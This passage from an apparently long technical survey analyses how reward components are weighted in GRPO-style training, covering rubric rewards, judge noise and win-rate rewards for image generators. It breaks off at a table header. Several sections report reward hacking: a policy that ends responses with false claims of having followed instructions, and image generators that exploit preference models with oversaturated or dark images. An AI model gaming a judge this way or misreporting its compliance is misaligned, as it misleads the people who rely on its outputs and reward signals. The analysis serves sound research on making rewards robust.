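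A lower bound on the weight, like the ones in JudgePanel, is more dependable because it doesn't shrink as the component improves, but it still has to be high enough. In this group the leak contributes −2.65 and the correct answer +1, so the check's weight must be at least 38 percent of the weight on correctness. The bounds that Qian and colleagues chose for their own rewards allow a component's weight to fall to a tenth of the verdict's, which would leave the leaking answer with a positive advantage.

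## Rubric rewards: importance, spread and judge noise

SAW and SA-MRPO set weights for two or three rewards that apply to every prompt. A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge model uses to grade an output, and it often has eight or more criteria that apply to only one prompt. The judge may also grade the same output differently the next time, which adds spread that a format check doesn't have. A method that gives more weight to criteria with more spread may therefore favor criteria that the judge grades inconsistently.

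### From grades to one reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models for medicine and science on rubric feedback. As Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, the judge in that work either gives a verdict on each criterion, which a weighted sum then combines, or reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating. With separate verdicts, the reward of rollout i is

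$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, s_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the rollout meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose that a prompt asks for a lighthouse keeper's diary entry, written in the first person:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5 | fail | pass |
| Fluent | 3 | pass | fail |
| Rich in detail | 3 | pass | fail |
| Well organised | 2 | pass | pass |
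| Points out of 13 | | 8 | 7 |

Response A gets the higher reward even though it isn't a diary entry by the keeper. If these are the only two rollouts in the group, GRPO gives A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1. The first-person criterion has the largest weight, but it would have to be worth more than 6 points to outweigh fluency and detail together, and more than 8 to outweigh all the other criteria combined.

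Stricter rules would prevent this, but training with them has worked poorly. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, tried a reward that a response earns only by meeting every required criterion. Their models barely changed, presumably because in most groups no response earned the reward, so all the responses tied. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, tested a veto for broken hard rules and a reward that emphasises the lowest-scoring criterion. With either method, all three models averaged 2.9 to 4.3 points lower across six benchmarks than with an equally weighted sum.

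### POW3R: more weight where rollouts differ

Tyagi and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, published POW3R in May 2026. They first measured how often criteria distinguish between rollouts from an untrained policy, using two models and 1,300 prompts. Some prompts came from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and others came from their own collection of questions about images.

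All rollouts passed the same 17 to 26 percent of the criteria and failed another 20 to 33 percent, depending on the model and the prompts. The weights people assigned were almost uncorrelated with the variance of the verdicts. Even among the most important criteria, only about half distinguished between rollouts.

POW3R keeps the human weights and multiplies each by a factor $\alpha_j$, which starts at 1. After each epoch, or pass through the training prompts, it calculates

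$$g_j = \sqrt{p_j(1-p_j) + 0.0001}, \qquad \hat\alpha_j = \mathrm{clip}\Big(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{g_j}{\bar g},\; 0.67,\; 1.5\Big)$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of rollouts that passed criterion j, and $\bar g$ is the weighted average of $g$ over the criteria in the same category, such as truthfulness or style. The factor then moves a fifth of the way towards $\hat\alpha_j$. POW3R rescales the weights so that every category keeps an equal share of the total.

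Suppose a category has two equally weighted criteria, one that every rollout passes and one that half of them pass. Their factors move towards 0.67 and 1.48, which would raise the second criterion's share of the category's weight from 50 to 69 percent. The bounds prevent POW3R from changing the ratio between two weights by more than a factor of about 2.2.

Tyagi and colleagues argue that fixed weights waste 45 to 51 percent of the training pressure on criteria from which the policy can't learn. That figure overstates the loss because it is a share of nominal weight. Such criteria cancel out of the advantages, and dividing by the standard deviation restores the size of the update. This division also cancels much of the 25 to 37 percent increase in reward spread that POW3R produces.

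Among the criteria that vary within a category, POW3R favours those with pass rates near one half. It also gives more influence to the few varying criteria in a category that is otherwise saturated. *RuACT* (2026), which uses a simplified version of POW3R as a baseline, does not change the weights of uniformly passed or failed criteria. *MatrixReward* (2026) also combines assigned importance with spread, and it lowers the weight of criteria that duplicate others.

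Tyagi and colleagues trained each model three times per reward, with 16 rollouts per prompt. These are the average test scores in percent:

| Model | Test | Untrained | Fixed weights | Equal categories | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Images | 42.6 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Images | 46.8 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Images | 34.1 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
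| Qwen3-8B | HealthBench | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | HealthBench | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

The test scores use the original human weights, so POW3R did better on the objective that the fixed weights were meant to optimise. This is stronger evidence than a gain on one reward at the expense of another would be. However, a little under half of the average gain over fixed weights came from giving the categories equal shares, which does not require measuring spread.

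POW3R also appeared to learn faster. It reportedly reached the same scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps, but two of the four comparisons use the slower baseline. Relative to the faster one, the range is 2 to 3.5. The researchers checked scores only every 83 steps, so these ratios are approximate.

POW3R's early lead is hard to explain. It had passed 46 percent by step 83, while the equal-category reward first passed 45 percent at step 166. But until the first epoch ends, every factor is 1 and the two rewards are identical. The image task has 8,000 training prompts and the published settings process 32 items per step, so by step 83 the run had covered at most 2,656 prompts, about a third of the first epoch. If the items are rollouts, the whole run would cover only 1,328 prompts. Either the code updates the factors more often than the paper describes, or something other than the reweighting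 produced the lead.

### Focal Reward: more weight where strong responses fall short

Huang and colleagues base their weights on how far a criterion's scores are from the maximum. Their judge compares every pair of rollouts in the group and scores both rollouts on every criterion from 0 to 10. A rollout gains 2 points for a clear win and 1 for a narrow win, and loses 2 for a clear loss and 1 for a narrow loss. Its reward $R_i$ is the sum of these points over all its comparisons.

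Focal Reward then estimates how saturated each criterion is among the stronger responses:

$$P_k = \frac{1}{10}\sum_i a_i\,\bar s_{ik}, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{R_i/10}}{\sum_m e^{R_m/10}}, \qquad \tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^2$$

Here $\bar s_{ik}$ is rollout i's average score on criterion k. If eight rollouts form a strict ranking with only clear wins, the top four account for 83 percent of the estimate. The method rescales the new weights so their total stays the same, then recalculates the rewards from the same scores without calling the judge again.

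In the diary example, suppose the weighted averages are 3 for first person, 9.5 for fluency, and 9 for detail and organisation. The first-person criterion then gets 98 percent of the weight, up from 38 percent. Huang and colleagues show a similar case. Fixed weights favoured a polished response that ignored an instruction to role-play in the first person, while Focal Reward favoured one that followed the instruction.

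The formula boosts criteria with low scores, so a trivial criterion that strong responses usually miss would get the same boost as an important one. If no response meets a criterion, POW3R lowers its factor towards 0.67, while Focal Reward gives it the largest possible boost. That boost does no harm if every score is exactly 0, but if the judge sometimes gives 1 or 2 at random, those points may decide the ranking.

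Focal Reward scored 1.4 to 2.5 points higher than the best fixed weights for each of three Qwen models, averaged over six benchmarks. The researchers tried it with equal starting weights and with starting weights suggested by GPT-4o. It scored higher than the same starting weights left fixed in 35 of 36 cases.

The improvement was mostly on criteria that were hard for the untrained model. For the 7-billion-parameter model on general prompts, the average score on those criteria rose from 3.24 to 5.24 with fixed weights and to 5.71 with Focal Reward. On easy criteria, the scores were 9.51 with fixed weights and 9.50 with Focal Reward. The two methods differed by only 0.04 points across all criteria, so the improvement barely shows in the overall average. Responses were about 20 percent shorter with Focal Reward, which suggests that the model didn't meet more criteria just by writing more.

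The ablations help answer whether weights need to change during training, which the SAW and SA-MRPO experiments left open. On four general benchmarks, this model averaged 46.1 with fixed equal weights and 48.6 with Focal Reward. When the researchers calculated the focal weights once and then froze them, the model averaged 46.0, no better than with equal weights. Estimating saturation from all rollouts equally, instead of mainly from the strong ones, gave 46.7. But the frozen weights reflect the start of training, so a fixed set based on the average weights over a full run might do better.

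Huang and colleagues also prove that weights of this form are optimal under some assumptions. One is that a criterion's useful signal grows with its room for improvement. Another is that the random variation is equally large for every criterion, which is doubtful when some criteria are much clearer to the judge than others.

### ENCORE and ODRPO: variation as a possible defect

Two other methods, ENCORE and ODRPO, treat variation as less trustworthy, but in different settings. POW3R and Focal Reward compare rollouts for the same prompt while training a policy. ENCORE builds a reward model before any policy training and measures variation across responses to tens of thousands of prompts. ODRPO trains a policy, but on one overall score from 1 to 10, so it has no separate criteria to weight.

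Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a Llama model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules. For each rule, they calculated the entropy of its ratings, which is zero if every rating is the same and highest if the ratings are spread evenly over the scale. Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the response that people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93. ENCORE therefore weights each rule by

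$$w_k \propto e^{-H_k/2}$$

where $H_k$ is the rule's entropy. On the safety tasks in RewardBench, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model chose the better response 88.5 percent of the time, compared with 85.5 percent with equal weights. With a different starting model, the figures were 83.1 and 77.7 percent. The paper reports no policy trained on these rewards.

Li, Chen and colleagues say that high-entropy ratings resemble random guessing, which may be true of their ten rules but isn't true in general. Their data contain equal numbers of preferred and rejected responses, so a pass-or-fail rule that passed every preferred response and failed every rejected one would have the highest possible entropy despite being perfectly accurate. A rule that gave every response the same rating would have zero entropy and get the largest weight, even though it couldn't distinguish preferred responses from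 rejected ones.

The gain may also come simply from correcting for differences in spread. Rules whose ratings have high entropy usually have a large spread too, so they have too much influence in a plain sum, and ENCORE's smaller weights partly correct this. Scaling every rule's ratings to the same spread before adding them would show how much of the gain remains.

ENCORE's finding doesn't contradict POW3R's, because ratings can vary widely across prompts without varying within any GRPO group. This can happen, for example, when only some prompts invite violence. The same applies to SAW's batch statistics.

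Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, measured how much a judge's scores vary for the same response. They generated eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts and had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge score each one 16 times. For some responses the standard deviation reached about 4.5. On a scale from 1 to 10, that means about half the scores were 1 and the rest were 10. The judge's instructions may be partly responsible, because they call for the lowest score if a response violates any requirement. If the judge's verdict on one requirement varies between runs, the score could jump from one end of the scale to the other.

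ODRPO replaces the score with a series of pass-or-fail thresholds: at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10. It then combines the thresholds the way GDPO combines separate rewards. Suppose eight rollouts deserve scores of 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8 and 9, but the judge gives one of the 8s a 1. Under GRPO, the gap in advantage between a 7 and the 9 shrinks from 3.0 to 0.9. Under ODRPO with equally weighted thresholds, the gap shrinks only from 5.1 to 5.0 before the batch step, because the mistake barely changes how many rollouts reach 8 or 9.

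The misjudged rollout doesn't benefit. Its advantage before the batch step is −17.2, when it should be +0.4. Keeping the single score and dividing only by the batch's standard deviation, as REINFORCE++ does, would also protect the other rollouts.

The full method gives more weight to thresholds that about half of the rollouts reach. One version also discounts thresholds below the group's median. With GRPO, that version raised the average over three benchmarks from 46.9 to 48.1 percent for one Qwen model and from 44.2 to 44.9 percent for another. Equal weights gave the first model 47.8 percent, so most of its gain came from splitting the score into thresholds.

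### Repeatable differences and scoring noise

Whether spread is useful depends on what causes it. Write a rollout's score on one component as

$$r_i = q_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $q_i$ is the average score that the judge would give this rollout over many attempts, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error in this attempt. The errors average zero by definition. If they are also independent of one another and equally large for every rollout, the component's variance within the group is on average the sum of two parts:

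$$\sigma_r^2 = \sigma_q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

The repeatable share is $\rho = \sigma_q^2/\sigma_r^2$. Effective weight counts both parts.

Without division by the standard deviation, a component with weight w contributes

$$U = \frac{w}{G}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,v_i$$

to the update, where $v_i$ is the direction that makes rollout i more likely. Averaging over the judge's errors replaces each $r_i$ with $q_i$, so the expected update is the same as with a perfectly consistent judge. A single update is less precise, however. The noise adds a variance of

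$$\frac{w^2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{G^2}\sum_i \lVert v_i - \bar v\rVert^2$$

which falls roughly in proportion to the number of rollouts.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also shrinks the useful part. With one component and a large group, the repeatable part of an advantage is

$$\frac{q_i - \bar q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}} = \sqrt{\rho}\;\frac{q_i - \bar q}{\sigma_q}$$

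If only a quarter of the variance is repeatable, the useful signal is half as large as it would be without noise. If all rollouts are equally good, none of the variance is repeatable, and the division turns the judge's errors into a full-strength update in a random direction, as with the random bonus in Wang's household tasks. Dropping the division doesn't entirely solve the problem, because AdamW also divides by the size of the gradients, which noise increases.

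Noise in one component also shrinks the signal from the others. Suppose two equally weighted, uncorrelated components each have a repeatable standard deviation of 0.1, and the second also has noise of 0.2. The noise raises the total's standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.24, so the useful signal from both components, relative to that standard deviation, falls to 58 percent of what it was. Noise then makes up two thirds of the total's variance. Normalising each component separately reduces that share to 40 percent and gives the first component half of the variance.

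Judge noise can also distort the results of methods that measure spread. POW3R's training judge disagreed with a stronger reference judge on 8.6 percent of verdicts. If errors were random and equally common on every criterion, about three quarters of groups of 16 rollouts would contain at least one false failure on a criterion that every rollout meets. In the category with two criteria, the saturated criterion would then move towards 75 percent of the other's weight, instead of 45 percent. Real errors probably cluster on ambiguous criteria, so clear ones would be affected less.

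Concentrating the weight on a few criteria increases noise, because errors on different criteria partly cancel when added. With ten equally weighted criteria and independent, equally large errors, the noise in the average is 32 percent of the noise in a single verdict. If one criterion has half the weight and the other nine share the rest equally, the noise is 53 percent of that in a single verdict. The 98 percent weight that Focal Reward puts on one criterion removes almost all of this benefit.

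Yazdani and colleagues derive the weights that give the best ratio of signal to noise, assuming that all criteria measure the same underlying quality:

$$w_j \propto \frac{P_j'}{P_j(1-P_j)}$$

Here $P_j$ is the probability that a response of a given quality passes criterion j, and $P_j'$ is how fast that probability rises with quality. More variation among equally good responses lowers the weight, because that variation is in the denominator. Their method estimates quality from the whole pattern of verdicts instead of using a weighted sum. It met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than GRPO, with one training run for each method. The assumption suits a rubric that measures one skill. It suits the diary prompt less well, because first-person writing is a separate requirement rather than evidence of general quality.

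### Scoring the same outputs twice

A developer can estimate the repeatable share by having the judge score a saved set of rollouts twice. The errors in the two scorings are independent, so only the repeatable part contributes to their covariance:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r^{(1)}, r^{(2)}) = \sigma_q^2, \qquad \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r^{(1)}-r^{(2)})^2\big] = \sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

The correlation between the two scorings therefore estimates ρ. It has to be computed within each group of rollouts, because differences between easy and hard prompts would make the judge look more consistent than it is.

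In the first worked group, the judge gave scores of 0.25, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.50. Suppose a second scoring of the same rollouts gives 0.50, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.50. Each set has a variance of 0.031, and their covariance is 0.016, so about half of the variance is repeatable. The judge's effective weight of 96 percent would then be about half signal and half noise. Four rollouts are far too few for a reliable estimate, but a few hundred groups would be enough. The check requires no training.

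The repeated scores in *ODRPO* allow a rough estimate of a real judge's noise. Patel, Wang and Dhillon report a median of 0.614 for Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that is 1 if all 16 scorings rank the eight responses identically. That implies an average rank correlation of 0.59 between two scorings. If ranks behave like scores, about 59 percent of the variance is repeatable, and GRPO's useful signal is about 77 percent of its noise-free size. Averaging two scores per response would raise the repeatable share to about 74 percent, and averaging 16 would raise it to 96 percent.

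However, more consistent scores helped only modestly. Patel and colleagues trained a model with MaxRL, a variant of GRPO that divides by the group's average reward, and used the most common of several scores. With one score per response, the trained model won 53.2 percent of comparisons with its untrained version. The best result with repeated scoring was 54.6 percent, using 16 scores. ODRPO won 57.2 percent with one score and 59.8 percent with 32. Its lead over MaxRL did not shrink as the scores became more consistent, which suggests that ODRPO doesn't work mainly by limiting noise. Its thresholds may help for another reason, such as giving extra credit for rare high scores. Using the most common score also does little to reduce noise when a judge alternates between 1 and 10, so averaging might have helped more.

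Scoring twice can't detect an error that the judge makes every time. A judge that always gives the same answer, for example because its sampling temperature is zero, would have a repeatable share of 100 percent whether or not its scores were right. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a policy that probably learned to exploit such an error. After GRPO training on a rubric-based reward called Rubric-ARM, the policy ended 133 of 541 responses with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of those endings claimed that the response had followed the instructions. Before training, it wrote only 10 such endings, one of which made that claim. The trained policy also broke 63 percent of the instructions about capital letters.

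## Image generation with Pref-GRPO: win rates in place of scores

When an image generator exploits a judge's consistent errors, the effect is visible in its images. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, an open text-to-image model, on two learned preference scores. With HPSv2, an earlier version of the preference model used in the watercolour runs, the score kept rising, but the images began to deteriorate around step 160 and became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. To fix this, the paper bases each image's reward on its win rate against the others in its group instead of its score.

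### Nearly equal scores, full-sized advantages

FLUX.1-dev turns random noise into an image over a series of steps. The training method, Flow-GRPO, adds fresh noise at each step, so one prompt can produce different images, and training can then change their probabilities. Wang and colleagues generate eight images per prompt from the same starting noise, which probably makes them look alike. A pointwise model gives such images nearly equal scores, and dividing by the scores' small standard deviation turns trivial differences into large advantages. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage" and argue that it pushes the policy toward tiny gains in the score until it exploits the reward model's quirks.

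The Pref-GRPO paper supports this with a formula in which the gradient is proportional to 1/σ. But the differences between scores shrink along with σ, so a group of near-identical images gets an update of ordinary size, not the enormous one the formula would give if those differences stayed the same. The problem is that this update may have nothing to do with quality.

HPSv2 led to hacking sooner than UnifiedReward, and its scores also varied less within groups. Wang and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, but it is weak evidence because the two models also differ in which images they score highly.

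### Every image against every other

Pref-GRPO shows a judge every pair of images in the group and replaces each image's score with its win rate:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} \mathbb{1}(i \text{ beats } j)$$

The term inside the sum is 1 if the judge prefers image i and 0 if it prefers image j. GRPO then calculates advantages from the win rates as usual, including dividing by their standard deviation. The judge is UnifiedReward-Think, a vision model that writes out its reasoning before choosing the better image.

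Wang and colleagues trained every version on the same 5,000 prompts. They tested how well the images matched their prompts on UniGenBench, their own benchmark, and on two older ones, GenEval and T2I-CompBench. ImageReward and Aesthetic are learned measures of image quality that none of the runs trained on:

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
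| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 plus CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 49.18 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | not reported | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 51.85 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO scored highest on every measure. Its largest gains over UnifiedReward on UniGenBench, about 12 to 13 points, were on rendering text and on prompts that require logical reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which grades that benchmark, agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 83 percent of 400 sample verdicts.

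The two quality measures are poor evidence that Pref-GRPO avoids reward hacking, because they also rose for the model trained on HPSv2, whose images were visibly oversaturated. The claim that Pref-GRPO reduces hacking therefore depends on the paper's sample images, in which it keeps the original model's look and shows neither the dark style nor the oversaturation.

Adding CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text, to HPSv2 reduced the oversaturation but did not remove it. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such rewards are vulnerable because each usually measures only one aspect of quality.

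Comparing every pair of images takes longer than scoring each image. Eight images need 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, and 16 images need 120 instead of 16. In the researchers' timing test, computing rewards took 7 seconds per step instead of 3 with groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with groups of 16. *Think Before You Score* (2026) uses pointwise rewards to train image generators partly because they make larger groups practical.

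Other researchers have since adopted the method. *AesRM* (2026) uses it to train video generators because its reward model already produces pairwise judgements, and *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) also uses the win rate as a reward. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) accepts the diagnosis but lists other remedies, including GRPO-Guard, which changes the clipping, and GARDO, which adapts the penalty for drifting from the original model.

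### The same scores, turned into win rates

Pref-GRPO uses a different judge from the UnifiedReward run, and it rewards images for winning comparisons rather than for their scores. To separate the effects of these two changes, Wang and colleagues trained another model on win rates calculated from UnifiedReward's pointwise scores. An image counted as beating every image in its group with a lower score. This kept the judge and its scores the same and changed only the reward calculated from them.

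Most of the improvement on the benchmarks came from changing the judge, and a small part came from the conversion. On UniGenBench, the conversion accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84 points (12 percent) that separate Pref-GRPO from direct training on UnifiedReward scores. Its share of the difference was 26 percent on GenEval, 19 percent on Aesthetic and 17 percent on ImageReward. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs, so gains this small could be due to chance.

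The sample images support the conversion more strongly. According to Wang and colleagues, it substantially reduced the drift towards dark pictures, although the judge was the same. They conclude that relative comparison is the main source of stability and that a judge built for comparison adds to it. The first claim is plausible for the visual artefacts, but the experiment does not establish the second, because UnifiedReward-Think, the judge built for comparison, also reasons before answering. Having it score each image on its own, with the same reasoning, would show how much of the remaining gain comes from comparing.

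Pref-GRPO says that converting scores to win rates helps because it increases the spread of rewards within each group. That explanation can't be right on its own, because GRPO divides by the spread, which cancels it out. If eight scores are evenly spaced, even only 0.001 apart, GRPO computes the same advantages from the scores as from the win rates, ranging from +1.53 for the best image to −1.53 for the worst.

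The conversion changes the advantages only when the scores are unevenly spaced. Suppose seven images score from 3.10 to 3.16 in steps of 0.01, and an eighth, darker image scores 3.40. With scores, the dark image gets an advantage of +2.59 and the other seven get negative advantages. With win rates, the dark image gets +1.53, and the three next-best images also get positive advantages. An exploit that raises the score sharply therefore spreads more slowly. Win rates also keep a single failed output from shrinking the differences between the valid ones. In the earlier example where one rejected output scored 0, the gap between the best and worst valid outputs shrank to 0.25 advantage units, but with win rates it would be 2.62.

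Win rates limit the influence of large errors in a score, but not of small, consistent ones. If a reward model scores darker images slightly higher and eight images differ only in darkness, their win rates will rank them perfectly by darkness. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that the method is robust to small biases.

The control run also ended with a higher UnifiedReward score than the run that trained on that score directly, 3.20 against 3.14. Converting scores to win rates therefore seems to have made optimisation more effective, rather than just preventing over-optimisation.

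Comparison can speed up reward hacking when the judge prefers the wrong things. In a preliminary experiment with a language model, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) had a judge choose between two solutions, with a reward of 1 for the chosen solution and 0 for the other. The policy learned to please the judge faster than a policy trained on judgements of one solution at a time, but the judge was no better at recognising correct solutions, because its preferences also depended on things other than correctness.

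### A fixed mean and a fixed spread

Win rates within a group always average one half, as explained earlier, because each comparison produces one win. If the judge's verdicts form a strict ranking, the win rates are 0, 1/(G − 1), 2/(G − 1) and so on up to 1. Their variance is the average of their squares minus the square of their mean:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=0}^{G-1}\frac{k^2}{(G-1)^2} - \frac14 = \frac{2G-1}{6(G-1)} - \frac14 = \frac{G+1}{12(G-1)}$$

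For eight outputs, the win rates have a variance of 9/84, or 0.107, and a standard deviation of 0.33. The standard deviation is 0.50 for two outputs and approaches 0.29 for very large groups. The formula does not depend on the quality of the outputs, so win rates within a group never saturate. They still run from 0 to 1 if every output improves.

A judge that flips a coin for every pair usually doesn't produce a strict ranking, because its verdicts often contradict one another. The expected variance of its win rates over G outputs is 1/(4(G − 1)), which gives a standard deviation of about 0.19 for eight outputs. Without ties, that standard deviation can't fall below 0.07, however contradictory the verdicts are, because each output has seven comparisons and can't win exactly half of them.

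Some judging errors produce the full spread of 0.33. Pref-GRPO judges each pair only once, so if a judge always chose the first image shown, and the images always appeared in numbered order, the win rates would rank the images perfectly by number. Such errors are a practical concern, because *Think Before You Score* found that one model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave inconsistent preferences for 54.7 percent of pairs when the order was reversed. Judging each pair in both orders, as in the watercolour runs, would remove this source of spread.

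The fixed spread matters most in a weighted sum. Suppose that a within-group win rate and a pointwise preference score have equal nominal weights and are uncorrelated. The win rate's effective weight then depends on how much the preference score varies:

| Spread of the preference score | Effective weight of a strict ranking | Effective weight of a coin-flipping judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 54% | 28% |
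| 0.10 | 91% | 78% |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | 98.9% |

As the policy's outputs become more alike, the preference score's spread shrinks and the win rate, now the high-variance component, comes to dominate the reward. This happens just when the judge is least likely to detect a real difference between outputs. The low-variance component would dominate only if the judge rated nearly every pair a tie.

Dropping GRPO's division, as Dr. GRPO does, doesn't prevent this. Without the division, a pointwise score has less influence in groups where the outputs barely differ. Converting the score to win rates before summing gives those small differences the same spread as large ones, which reintroduces the amplification that Wang and colleagues set out to avoid. The spread is at least predictable, so a developer can choose the coefficient accordingly. In groups of eight, a strict win rate with a coefficient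 of 0.1 has a weighted spread of 0.033.

Wang and colleagues tried one such sum, adding a CLIP score to the win rate. UniGenBench rose from 69.46 to 70.02 and GenEval from 70.53 to 71.26, while ImageReward fell from 1.44 to 1.41 and Aesthetic from 6.52 to 6.44. They saw no obvious reward hacking and suggest that the win rate stabilised training. Alternatively, the win rate may have outweighed CLIP. If the two had equal coefficients and CLIP's spread was 0.02, for example, CLIP would have accounted for less than half a percent of the summed reward's variance. The paper gives neither CLIP's coefficient nor the two spreads, so we can't tell from this result which explanation is right.

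They also tested random errors by reversing each verdict with a probability of 10 percent. UniGenBench fell from 69.46 to 67.92 and GenEval from 70.53 to 70.12, but both stayed above every run trained on scores. A small loss is expected because, with a strict ranking of eight images, the reversals reduce the average differences between win rates by a fifth and add a little noise. After GRPO's division, about 92 percent of the useful signal remains. Random reversals are a mild test, however, because they favour no particular kind of image. A judge that made the same mistake about every dark image would be far more harmful at the same error rate.

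### An average that training cannot raise

If the average win rate is always one half, it isn't obvious how training on it can improve anything. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* provides an explanation by separating two effects of an output y. One is the reward that y can expect for itself, own(y). The other is its effect on the rest of the group, ext(y), the total reward that the other outputs can expect when y is among them. For any reward that treats the other outputs alike, the paper proves that GRPO without the division on average increases the probability of outputs with a high value of

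$$\mathrm{own}(y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{ext}(y), \qquad \alpha = -\frac{1}{G-1}$$

An update that exactly followed the group's average reward would have α = 1, because the average counts every output's gain equally. For an ordinary pointwise score, the choice of α makes no difference, because an output doesn't affect the others' scores and ext(y) is constant.

Every win for y is a loss for another output in its group, so the group's win rates add up to a constant, and ext(y) equals a constant minus own(y). Up to a constant, the expression is then (1 − α) own(y). This is zero when α = 1, so win rates would give no training signal to an update that followed the average reward. With GRPO's α, it is G/(G − 1) times own(y). GRPO credits an output with its wins and the losses it causes, so it trains the policy to produce outputs that beat its current ones.

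The factor G/(G − 1) has a simple origin. When an output's pointwise score rises by 1, the group's average rises by 1/G, so its lead over the average rises by only 1 − 1/G. When its win rate rises, the average stays at one half and it keeps the whole gain. The same paper derives a different correction for a pairwise diversity bonus, which rewards each output for its average difference from the others. These are the weights that GRPO gives the three kinds of component, relative to a pointwise score with the same coefficient:

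| Component | Following the average reward | GRPO, groups of 2 | GRPO, groups of 4 | GRPO, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Within-group win rate | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| Diversity bonus | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The paper describes Pref-GRPO as harmless when the win rate is the only reward, since the factor then changes only the size of the update. In a weighted sum, the factor raises the win rate's effective weight to 14 percent above its coefficient in groups of eight, and to twice its coefficient in groups of two. The increase for groups of eight is small compared with the effect of spread.

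The effect on diversity is more serious, and it matters to a developer who doesn't want a policy to repeat one winning picture. In one experiment, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model chose among four answers worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and an answer earned a bonus for differing from the rest of its group. With groups of two, the model always chose the best answer, at bonus coefficients of 0, 1 and 5. With groups of four and a coefficient of 3, it chose the four answers 54, 29, 13 and 5 percent of the time, which is close to the best policy for a coefficient of 1. A larger coefficient can therefore correct the loss of diversity in groups of four, but no coefficient can correct it in groups of two.

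Producing outputs that beat the current ones leads to steady improvement if the judge's preferences are consistent, but those preferences might form a circle. Suppose a judge prefers saturated images to plain ones, dark images to saturated ones and plain images to dark ones. If the policy produces 60 percent plain images and 20 percent of each other kind, a saturated image wins 70 percent of its comparisons on average, a plain one 50 percent and a dark one 30 percent. Training moves the policy towards saturated images until dark ones win most often, then towards dark ones until plain ones do. The paper proves that, in general, GRPO's updates on such a reward don't follow the gradient of any objective, so there may be nothing for training to maximise. Wang and colleagues don't report how often their judge's preferences formed circles.

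### Rivals that stay the same

A fixed reference pool, like the one in the watercolour runs, avoids these complications. An output's win rate against the pool doesn't depend on the rest of its group, so it behaves like a pointwise score, and its average can rise as the policy improves. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports such a rise in an evaluation that compared trained image generators with a frozen copy of the original model. The trained generators won 53.7 percent of comparisons when their reward model was trained on about 10,000 human preferences, and 64.2 percent when it was trained on about 5.6 million.

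A win rate against a fixed pool can saturate, whereas a within-group win rate continues to influence training. A developer who trains on within-group win rates can still track progress by occasionally comparing the model with a frozen one, without affecting the training reward.

### GOPO: ranks alone

In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested ranks on language models. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, scores each response with an ordinary reward model, sorts the group and assigns evenly spaced advantages from +2 for the best response to −2 for the worst. Choi and colleagues argue that the order of the scores is more reliable than the size of the differences, because learned reward models mostly train on pairs of responses.

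For a strict ranking, these advantages equal 4(w − ½), where w is the win rate. In a group of eight, they are therefore 1.31 times the advantages that GRPO would calculate from win rates. Apart from this factor, GOPO does the same as the control experiment in *Pref-GRPO*, but with language models instead of an image generator.

Choi and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models to summarise Reddit posts and to chat. At each checkpoint, GPT-5 compared responses from the GOPO model and the GRPO model. These are GOPO's average win rates over all checkpoints and three sampling temperatures:

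| Model | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
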